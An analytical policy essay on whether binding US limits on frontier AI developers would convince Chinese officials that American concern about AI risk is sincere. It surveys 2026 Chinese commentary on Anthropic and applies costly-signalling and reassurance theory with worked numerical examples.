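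The usual answer is that a small lead is also easy to lose. Anthropic argues that computing power will matter more as AI takes over research, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which help them build the next model. If so, today's lead of several months could grow into a lasting one. Abiri accepts that giving up rules might be rational if being a year ahead brought decisive advantages. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI progress is about to become much faster, and his evidence on the gap, which ends in early 2025, can't settle that.

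On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and says that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. That research may well apply to reporting and audits, but it is much less relevant to a compute cap, which is meant to slow developers down.

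Abiri's third point is probably his best. If hurried development produces a model that escapes control or helps terrorists make a biological weapon, Americans suffer whether or not their country was ahead. Bessent treats a Chinese lead as the biggest risk, and Abiri would ask him to compare it with the risks the race itself creates. A country could sensibly give up a month of its lead to avoid a large enough chance of disaster. This holds even if China never slows down, although the benefit is smaller if a Chinese company then causes the same disaster.

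### Cheap limits and convincing ones

The limits that are easiest to defend against the competitiveness objection are the least likely to convince Beijing that the US is sincere. A law that shortens the US lead by three to six days is easy to defend in Congress but is weak evidence of sincerity. Giving up several months would be more convincing, but a cap that did this would be much harder to pass.

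Bessent and Trump have unintentionally made such a cap a more informative signal. They have insisted so often that the US must stay ahead that Beijing would have good reason to notice if they imposed binding limits on American companies anyway.

One compromise is to put a time limit on the restrictions. Six months at half speed would shrink the US lead by three months if China didn't slow down, or by one and a half if China slowed to three quarters of its speed. If the US started seven months ahead, it would still have a lead of at least four months. But if the lead is really only three months, the US could lose all of it, so Washington would want a more reliable estimate before trying this.

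It also matters whether the limits hurt American companies or shrink the American lead. If China depended so heavily on American models that both countries slowed down together, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose revenue but the US would stay as far ahead as before. A government that wanted to contain China might accept that.

Even if the lead did shrink, Beijing might not value the lost months as highly as Washington does. Alexander, relying mostly on private conversations, describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. If Chinese leaders still think this way, they may see giving up a few months of lead as a small sacrifice.

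## How Chinese officials and analysts have read American restraint

Congress has never passed a binding limit on frontier developers, so nobody knows how Beijing would react to one. But in 2026 Chinese officials, state media and scholars commented on several smaller acts of American restraint. Most of the comments were hostile, but the objections varied, and a law would address some of them much better than others.

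### The conditions of 30 August

On 30 August 2026, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit to the United States, Yuyuan Tantian published a WeChat post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account said that before any "substantive" discussion of AI, Washington had to prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, presumably the ones Washington wants for Chinese companies. It also said that the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition" had to be "drawn jointly by all participating parties".

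Bloomberg describes this China Central Television affiliate as a frequent channel for signalling official thinking. Its posts carry more weight than a columnist's, but they don't commit the government to anything. The conditions seem to have been an opening bid, since by the end of Xi's visit China had agreed to set up the AI Dialogue even though Congress had passed no new rules for American companies. Beijing could still say that the talks have not become "substantive".

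Washington could meet the demand about its own companies by passing a law, but it can't set joint limits by itself. Yuyuan Tantian accused the US of trying to turn its own safety boundaries into "the default rules for the entire world", and of asking China to accept an order partly defined by American companies. If Congress set a cap for American developers and then invited China to match it, a Chinese official could make the same complaint. China could accept the invitation more easily if the two governments could negotiate the cap.

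Much of the post attacks Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) contrasted Amodei's vision of a "stunningly beautiful" future with what it described as growing opposition to Anthropic in American society and doubts about monopoly by technology giants. It also recalled a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. But the account also complained that the US government had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding security boundaries around AI. A binding limit would directly answer this complaint that Washington regulates too little.

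Beijing also has difficulty separating security from competition. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that Alibaba banned Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database classed a flaw in the model as an implanted backdoor. The Trump administration has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. The centre warns that such measures could escalate and wreck the dialogue. An American trying to judge whether the classification of Claude was really about security would have little more evidence than a Chinese official trying to judge the chip controls.

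### June: a pause proposed by a company going public

In June Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Chinese readers already had reasons to distrust the company. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, it had published its *2028* paper on extending the American lead. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had urged tougher measures against China instead of dialogue. Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June, published the offer on 4 June, and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June.

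In a detailed reply, Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argued that a reputation for safety is Anthropic's main selling point and helps to raise its valuation. In their view, the figures in Anthropic's report, such as the share of code that Claude writes, were meant to show that danger was close but also showed investors how advanced the company was. They also noted that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Three months later, in September, Amodei explained that he had thought the models of 2023 too weak for a pause to be useful.

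They also thought the plan was unworkable. A company could announce that it had slowed down and keep training in private, and models would advance several generations while governments negotiated. Thousands of startups and academic laboratories would be outside any deal. They concluded that without state enforcement, a company's initiative could become a tool of geopolitical competition.

This is partly an argument for binding limits. However, Yao and colleagues doubt that any country would choose to restrict its own capabilities. If such restrictions are as rare as they think, an American law imposing them would give Beijing good evidence of US sincerity.

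Chinese officials' and analysts' treatment of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is less encouraging for the theory of costly signals. Anthropic refused a Department of Defense request to remove two contract restrictions, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said the designation would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

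An insincere company would probably not give up billions to keep a safety rule. The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions drew lively commentary in China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*. But Yao and colleagues saw the restrictions as part of Anthropic's brand. In their view, both restrictions mainly protect the American public and leave foreign military and intelligence work largely untouched. They cite a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, partly to help design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's willingness to lose money to protect Americans therefore gave Chinese readers no particular reason to feel safer.

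Other critics denied the danger. Chen Jing (2026), in *AI巨头喊“刹车”，小心被算计*, a commentary on the Global Times' Chinese-language site, warned readers not to be outwitted by AI giants calling for the brakes. Chen called recursive self-improvement speculative and fears of human extinction absurd. He argued that people still set the goals, design the systems and check the results, however much of the code AI writes.

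Chen and the Fudan researchers both relied on Western critics. Each cited Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubts that current language models can reach human-level intelligence. Yao and colleagues also quoted Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" and Sacks's argument that Anthropic wanted government protection from cheaper rivals.

### September: who answered Amodei

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked American developers to slow down and the US government to tighten its restrictions on China. He wrote that the restrictions, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", so Chinese analysts could see from the essay itself that he wanted to hold China back.

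Press accounts differ over which part of the Chinese government responded to the essay. According to Stan, the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof of America's pursuit of technological hegemony. But the wording closely matches *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), a statement the ministry made three days before the essay appeared. The ministry was answering American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. It called distillation a common practice, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to contain Chinese firms. It also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI.

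On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry did respond to a question about the essay. Wu and Cao (2026) reported the exchange for Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*. A journalist asked about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. He did not say whether companies should slow down.

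English-language reports, including ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), translated the key phrase in Guo's remark as "fearmongering", which sounds like a dismissal of AI risk. The Chinese phrase could also refer to the portrayal of China as a threat. Xinhua's headline supports the first reading, since it mentions "AI threat narratives". One Global Times article described the remark as a response to the slowdown debate, but an article two days later described it as a response to Amodei's claim about China. The remark is therefore poor evidence that Beijing thinks the danger of AI is invented.

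The "Cold War" accusation that some headlines attributed to Beijing came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's view that the essay's real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" and shut the country out of global governance. The editorial also treated loss of control of AI as a real danger, warning that excluding China would increase the risk.

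Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) cited three experts who criticized Amodei for different reasons. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to deny it chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models.

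Liu Shaoshan, who used to work with Amodei and now heads research on AI-controlled robots at an institute in Shenzhen, was more interested in the company's valuation. Once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, he said, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" and value it accordingly. Liu still thought the long-term risks deserved serious attention.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, put the containment objection more mildly to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei would answer that the restrictions give democracies enough time to slow down safely. That is coherent for an American audience, but China would have to accept a weaker position in return for American caution.

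On 18 September, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that a company which sincerely believed in slowing down would behave accordingly. It listed Anthropic's deals for computing power: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX. Amodei's essay had also appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares.

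The test is fair, but the deals are inconclusive. Anthropic could use the computing power to serve customers or study safety, and Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would let companies keep all their chips. But a company that owes this much for computing power will find it harder to forgo new models that bring in revenue. Under a legal limit, its spending plans would matter less as evidence, because the company would have to comply whatever it had promised its suppliers.

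Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan's China Institute said that rules requiring tests and outside audits would mostly slow large companies' competitors, because large companies can absorb the cost much more easily than small ones. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics, saw the demands as a way to preserve American technological dominance.

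### What a binding limit would answer

Qi quotes another sceptic, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow while it keeps going. Ma argued that a country struggling to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down.

A law that bound only American developers would contradict Ma's account, since it would require nothing of anyone else. A conditional offer would fit the account quite well. A limit passed by Congress would not affect all the other objections in the same way.

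| Objection | Who made it | What a binding American limit would change |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative | Chen Jing | Little, since a law can show that Americans fear the danger but not that they are right |
| Companies profit from warning about AI | The Fudan centre, Zhang Xiaorong, Liu Shaoshan | A lot, if the limit costs them more than the publicity is worth |
| Audits and tests keep out smaller rivals | Liu Dian | A lot, if small developers are exempt |
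| American companies won't really slow down | Ma Jihua | A lot, if outsiders can confirm that they have |
| Washington wants to hold China back | The Global Times editorial, Xiang Ligang, Liang Huaixin | Almost nothing while it also tightens chip controls |
| Americans write the rules for everyone | Yuyuan Tantian | Little, unless China helps to set the threshold |

A binding limit would best answer the commercial objections, which Chinese critics share with Americans such as Sacks. A law that hurt large American companies might persuade sceptics in both countries that American fear of AI was real. It would do less to answer the objections about containment, because Xiang could accept that Congress sincerely feared AI and still say that it was denying China chips.

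### When Washington used legal force

One American restriction in 2026 was both binding and costly to a leading developer. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June, the day after Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it withdrew the models from all customers.

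The order had some features of a costly signal. Washington had taken a leading American company's newest models off the market, against the company's wishes, because it thought them dangerous. Yet *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang 2026), published by the state-run China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics and described it as part of Washington's tightening grip on frontier AI. Yao and colleagues at Fudan joked that Trump and his commerce secretary might have read Anthropic's call for a pause and decided to act before the window closed.

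Wang and Zhang's reaction is understandable because the government's order named foreigners as the people to keep out. Americans lost access only because of Anthropic's practical difficulties. A rule that stopped the company from training or using a dangerous model for anyone, including Americans, would be much harder to describe as a Cold War tactic. The order is the closest case so far to a binding limit on an American developer, and it suggests that a restriction aimed at Chinese readers will not impress them, even if it is legally binding and costly.

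The government's evaluation framework for frontier models might have made a better impression. In the August newspaper article *The White House Convenes the AI Companies*, Yao (2026) argued that the framework treats closed-source and open-source models differently. If the Center for American Progress is right that Chinese open-weight models are exempt, the framework burdens OpenAI more than Alibaba. Yuyuan Tantian demanded something fairly close to this ten days later, but the account wanted proof, and the administration has kept the framework secret.

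California's SB 53 is public and binds American developers, but none of the experts Qi quoted mentioned it. It is unclear whether other Chinese analysts have given it more attention.

### The accord, the training delay and OpenAI's limit

The reactions to Amodei's essay came before the White House Accord of 29 September and before Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's proposal for common limits, both announced on 30 November. It is unclear whether anyone in the Chinese government has replied to these later steps. The earlier objections only suggest what a sceptic in Beijing might say about them.

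The accord's signatories promise outside evaluators and several layers of auditing, similar to what Yuyuan Tantian demanded. Trump also personally backed the accord, so it is not merely a company's initiative. But the signatories can withdraw, and Yao and colleagues had already argued that company promises achieve little unless a state enforces them.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception to Ma's prediction, since a leading company put off a training run while its rivals carried on. Zhang had suggested in September that talk of slowing down could help Anthropic's share sale by making weaker growth look like responsible leadership, and he could point to the rise in the company's shares on the day of the announcement. Amodei also renewed his demands for strong export controls alongside the delay, so the containment objection would still largely apply.

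OpenAI's perplexity limit would at least hold every participating company to the same number. But Chinese developers might question a number chosen by an American company, which is what Yuyuan Tantian objected to. Altman and Brockman have not yet chosen the number, so they could still invite Chinese researchers to help set it.

### Chinese support for controls on AI

Xi's statements in July and November on keeping AI under control did not call for slower development. *MFA Regular Press Conference* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the July speech as four observations on global governance, and the speech's Chinese title called for a fair and reasonable system built jointly. Xi's interest in who makes the rules matches Yuyuan Tantian's insistence on drawing the line together. He has left room to accept limits that China helps write and to reject ones that Washington presents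 to it.

Other parts of the state share the concern about safety. The Associated Press reported in September that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Those risks probably include threats to the Communist Party's control of information as well as runaway models, so American officials should not assume that he is worried about the same things as Amodei.

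Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, were due to join Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 for a discussion of AI as an existential threat. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* called them "CCP-backed academics" and accused Beijing of encouraging Americans to restrain their own technology. Critics in each country suspect that the other's warnings about AI are meant to slow their own country down.

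MIRI quotes a warning that, in the long term, there will be a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". It also lists China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by governments, and a Chinese association for AI safety and development that serves as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. So Chen Jing does not speak for everyone in China. But someone who fears extinction may not believe that American restraint is sincere or think that China should match it.

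Xiao Qian has expressed both attitudes. Three months before criticising Amodei in the Global Times, Xiao contributed an essay to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua collection on AI in China and the United States. The essay describes AI safety as a subject for cooperation that the two countries should not neglect. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao considers how they could work together on more areas of AI. The centre behind the collection has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

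Xiao may have changed position over the summer, but a simpler explanation is that Xiao wants the two governments to work together on AI safety and also thinks Amodei is protecting his company, Anthropic. A binding limit would separate the question of cooperation from that of Amodei's motives better than another essay by him could, because the US government would be imposing it.

Chinese experts had been more hopeful when the two governments agreed to hold talks. After the May summit, aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described the planned dialogue as ending a two-year freeze and said it could lead to something more substantial. The optimism it reported contrasts with the anger in September. In May the governments were proposing to talk as equals, whereas Amodei was proposing that one side fall further behind. The comparison is loose,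 since agreeing to talk required no concessions from either side, but it fits Chinese officials' emphasis on equality.

### What officials may think in private

State media are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders believe. The Global Times chooses which experts to quote, and its English edition is written for foreigners. It also printed several articles on the subject within a week of Amodei's essay, while Washington and Beijing were preparing for a summit. Criticising American companies at that point could strengthen China's position in the talks, whatever its officials thought of the risk.

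Even so, the newspaper was not consistent about the danger. Another Global Times report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), cites an expert's warning that no winner of the race could escape AI risks. It also criticises American officials for putting their lead ahead of safety. That argument would be hard to reconcile with a firm official view that the risks were imaginary.

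Scholars who meet Americans privately describe more agreement than newspapers do. An English-language essay from CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI's direction, and that more of them now think "some risks are simply too large for any country to handle independently". People who attend such meetings probably care more about cooperation than most officials do. But the centre also fears escalation, which shows that its researchers were not just repeating good news.

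People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious that Anthropic's Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon against China, and had asked why the company was denying China access for normal purposes. If this is right, those officials see the power of American models as real rather than as marketing. They worry about what the US government might do with the models, which is different from worrying about losing control of AI.

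A limit that only slowed the training of new models would do little to ease this worry, because American agencies could keep using the models they already had. The June order on Mythos 5 probably looked worse to Beijing, because it named foreigners and did not restrict the US government's own use. Chinese officials with this worry would have more reason to welcome an American law if it also restricted the use of frontier models for offensive hacking, including by the National Security Agency.

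## When restraint reveals intentions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon put billions of dollars at risk but won the company little trust from researchers at Fudan University. Theories of signalling, which scholars of international relations borrowed from economics, explain when a costly act convinces others.

### Costs that only a sincere government would pay

Suppose that Beijing is dealing with one of two kinds of American government. A sincere one believes that frontier AI is dangerous. An insincere one doesn't, but wants Beijing to think that it does, because China might then slow its own developers. A limit separates the two if it costs more than an insincere government gains by being believed, but no more than a sincere one gains:

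insincere government's gain < cost of the limit ≤ sincere government's gain

A sincere government can gain more because it also wants the limit for its own sake. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that being believed is worth 7 to either government and that a sincere one values the extra safety at 6. The sincere government gains 13, so it would accept a limit with a downside of 10, while an insincere government would refuse. Both would adopt a limit with a downside of 5, and neither would adopt one with a downside of 15.

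China could spoil the signal by rewarding it too generously. If the limit left an insincere government 10 units worse off, and Beijing offered it concessions worth 12 units in return, that government would adopt the limit too. A limit that wins votes at home has the same problem, because a government that cared nothing about AI risk might adopt it for the votes.

Beijing also has to guess what an insincere party would gain from restraint. If a reputation for safety is as valuable to Anthropic as the Fudan researchers thought, a company that cared only about its brand might also have accepted the losses from the Pentagon dispute.

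### How far a limit could move Beijing

Real governments are less predictable than this. A sincere one might fail to get a cap through Congress, and an insincere one might pass a cap to please voters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, allows for both. If *p* is Beijing's belief that Washington is sincere, its belief after Washington adopts a limit should be:

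*p* × (chance that a sincere government adopts it) ÷ [*p* × (chance that a sincere government adopts it) + (1 − *p*) × (chance that an insincere government adopts it)]

In an example with invented numbers, Beijing starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington really fears AI. It thinks a sincere government would adopt a binding cap half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time. If Washington adopts the cap, Beijing's estimate rises to 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 56 per cent.

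| What Washington does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Beijing's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a binding cap | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Backs a voluntary accord | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Adopts a cap and tightens export controls | 30% | 25% | 23% |

The binding cap is persuasive because a sincere government is five times as likely to adopt it as an insincere one. Almost any government would back a voluntary accord, so Beijing learns little from one. Combining the cap with tighter export controls makes it weaker evidence, because the controls hold China back while American companies slow down. An insincere government would then lose less by adopting the cap, and some sincere governments would leave out the controls because they wanted China's cooperation.

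If Beijing were more suspicious and saw only a 5 per cent chance that Washington was sincere, the same cap would raise that estimate only to 21 per cent. Inaction would also be evidence. If Washington passed up a clear chance to adopt the cap, an estimate of 20 per cent should fall to about 12 per cent.

All of this concerns whether Washington believes the risk is real. Beijing's belief about containment needs a separate calculation. Suppose Beijing also starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington is not trying to contain China. A cap would shrink the American lead, so a government seeking containment should be somewhat less willing to adopt one, perhaps 20 per cent of the time against 30 per cent for a government that was not. A cap would then raise Beijing's estimate to 27 per cent. But if Washington also tightened export controls, and a government not seeking containment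 would do both only 5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for one that was, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. With these numbers, a cap joined to tighter controls slightly strengthens the signal that Washington believes the risk is real, but makes Beijing much more confident that Washington is trying to contain China.

### Four kinds of cost

Governments can back up a signal in different ways, some more convincing than others. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A leader who sinks costs spends resources at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands arranges to suffer later for breaking a promise, usually through punishment by voters. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) credits this work with clarifying the difference between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often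 confused. Sinking costs can reveal what a government already wants, and tying hands can also change what it will want to do later.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later actions affect that cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but suffers less if it later carries out a threat to fight. For a promise of restraint, the equivalent would be a deposit that the government gets back by keeping the promise.

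Most proposed limits on AI developers involve installment costs.

| Limit | Main kind of cost | Weakness as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Installment: progress lost each month | The government can repeal it and stop paying |
| Capability cap or if-then requirement | Installment, starting when a model reaches the threshold | It may cost nothing for years |
| Waiting period before a new model can do AI research | Installment, with each new model | Developers may define "new" narrowly |
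| Release licensing | Installment: sales lost or delayed | Developers can still use the model internally |
| Required audits | Installment, but small | An insincere government could easily afford them |
| Voluntary accord | Tied hands, loosely | Signatories lose little by leaving |
| Promise to slow down if China does | Tied hands | It costs almost nothing if China refuses |
| One delayed training run | Sunk | The company pays, so it says little about the government |
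| Inspection equipment bought before a deal | Reducible: it pays off only if the deal goes ahead | It is cheap compared with a lost lead |

Real signals usually mix several kinds, as Quek points out, and a compute cap can also tie hands. It firmly ties the hands of developers, who face penalties for breaking it, but it ties the government's hands only to the extent that voters would punish Congress for repealing it. The government's commitment matters because an observer will discount future sacrifices that the sender might stop making, and Quek argues that such a signal may need tied hands to support it.

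### Reassurance between distrustful states

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines how two states that fear each other can build trust. Its central result is that costly signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. The theory concerns a state's intentions towards its rival, so it bears more on whether Washington wants to contain China than on whether it fears AI.

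*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a two-round version of the model. In each round, both states simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Each state knows its own type but not the other's.

| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
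|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The second round matters more, because payoffs in the first are only a fraction *a* of those in the table. Suppose each state thinks the other has a 20 per cent chance of being benign. A hostile state that defects at once expects to gain 0.2 × 2*a* = 0.4*a* in the first round and nothing in the second, because it has shown its type and the other will defect too. If it pretends to be benign, it expects to lose 0.6*a* in the first round but gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in the second by cheating a partner that now trusts it. Pretending is better if 0.4 − 0.6*a* is more than 0.4*a*, that is, if *a* is below 0.4.

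A benign state that cooperates expects to lose 0.4*a* in the first round and to gain 0.4 from mutual cooperation in the second. If it defects, it expects to gain 0.2*a* in the first round and nothing in the second. It will therefore cooperate if *a* is at most about 0.67.

A first step that matters between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the main issue will distinguish a hostile state from a benign one. A hostile state would also take a smaller step to win trust, and a benign one would be too afraid to take a larger one. If each side started with one-third trust, the range would run from 67 to 200 per cent. The less two states trust each other, the smaller the first step has to be and the more precisely they have to judge its size.

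This gives some support to Osgood's advice to begin with a modest concession. But a concession can be too modest to reveal intentions. An American government bent on containment could accept an audit law that delayed its companies by a few days, then exploit any trust the law earned. A temporary cap that used up part of the American lead would be a better test, though nobody can measure its stakes well enough to be confident that it falls in the range.

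### What experiments have found

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions they collected 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which a player could earn up to a dollar. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess.

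Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the first round was worth more. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when that round was worth least, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth most. Players also became more confident in a cooperative partner as the stakes rose. Pairs of benign players did best at middling stakes, as the theory predicts.

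Even so, far fewer benign pairs cooperated than the theory predicts. With all levels of trust combined, the share of pairs in which both players cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent. It reached 54 per cent when players started with high trust. With low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes.

Excessive suspicion caused much of the trouble. Benign players defected 43.4 per cent of the time in situations where a rational benign player would have cooperated at the start. In one such situation, with high trust, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents over the game, while defecting earned 65 cents. Yoder and Haynes also found that when a partner cooperated, benign players who had defected raised their trust by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated.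 The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

Students playing for a dollar differ too much from Chinese leaders to represent them well. Officials have more experience and better information, but they also have more to lose from misplaced trust. The lowest level of trust in the experiment was one third, and Beijing's trust in Washington may well be lower. If officials are as suspicious as the students were, a 56 per cent belief calculated by Bayes' rule is an optimistic estimate of how much trust a binding cap could produce.

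Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They also read what the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
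|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost improved credibility only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. For the other three kinds of cost, people rated a low-cost signal no higher than a costless one. Drawing on Fearon's work, Quek suggests this may be because a half-hearted signal implies that the sender can't support a bigger one. Installment costs did worst, with a rating at a cost of 10 that was not significantly higher than at zero.

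These results are discouraging for binding limits, most of which rely on installment costs. A light audit law might earn no more trust than a speech, though a deposit might earn more than its size suggests. But the people in these experiments judged threats between imaginary countries, so the results are only a loose guide to how Chinese officials would judge an American promise of restraint.

An earlier experiment that Quek describes also gives reason for caution. He had people play a game in which one side could pay a sunk cost to back up a threat. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay, so the payment was informative. But the players receiving the threat were equally likely to back down whether or not they saw a payment.

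Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a determined state can usually find threats that do it little harm, but the best-known ways to show goodwill make even an honest state more vulnerable. An American government that sincerely feared AI might therefore refuse a cap because China could exploit it, and Beijing might wrongly take the refusal as proof of insincerity.

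Yoder also points out that the receiver often can't tell which issue motivated a friendly act. A state with hostile aims will try to link the act to whatever its rival cares about most. For instance, Washington might present a limit it adopted for fear of accidents as proof that it accepted China's rise.

### When the prize is dominance

A state gaining power has a further problem, because its good behaviour while it is weak may not last once it is strong. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which the United States gets AI so powerful that it could impose its will on every rival indefinitely, which specialists call a decisive strategic advantage. They are not sure this is possible, but they worry that a rival who feared it might start a war to prevent it. By "restraint" they mean that Washington would choose not to threaten a rival's survival even if it had this advantage.

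Their work is about promises about how powerful AI will be used. It explicitly excludes decisions not to develop such AI, so its conclusions need care when applied to caps on American companies.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make a promise of restraint hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a loss that looks large today may look trivial to a country that could dominate the world. The type shift problem is that a government may change its aims, because new leaders take over or power they never had tempts the same leaders.

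Sunk costs cannot signal restraint because of the power shift problem. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to convince its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and go on to dominate. The rival learns nothing from the signal, since the aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

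Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the prize, which is 50 here. Aggressive and restrained governments would then make the same promise and keep it. The rival still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but would have less reason to care. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign opinion.

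Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs because these create a material reason to keep the promise. For example, the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might have to be enormously valuable to outweigh the gains from breaking the promise, and a dominant United States might take them back by force.

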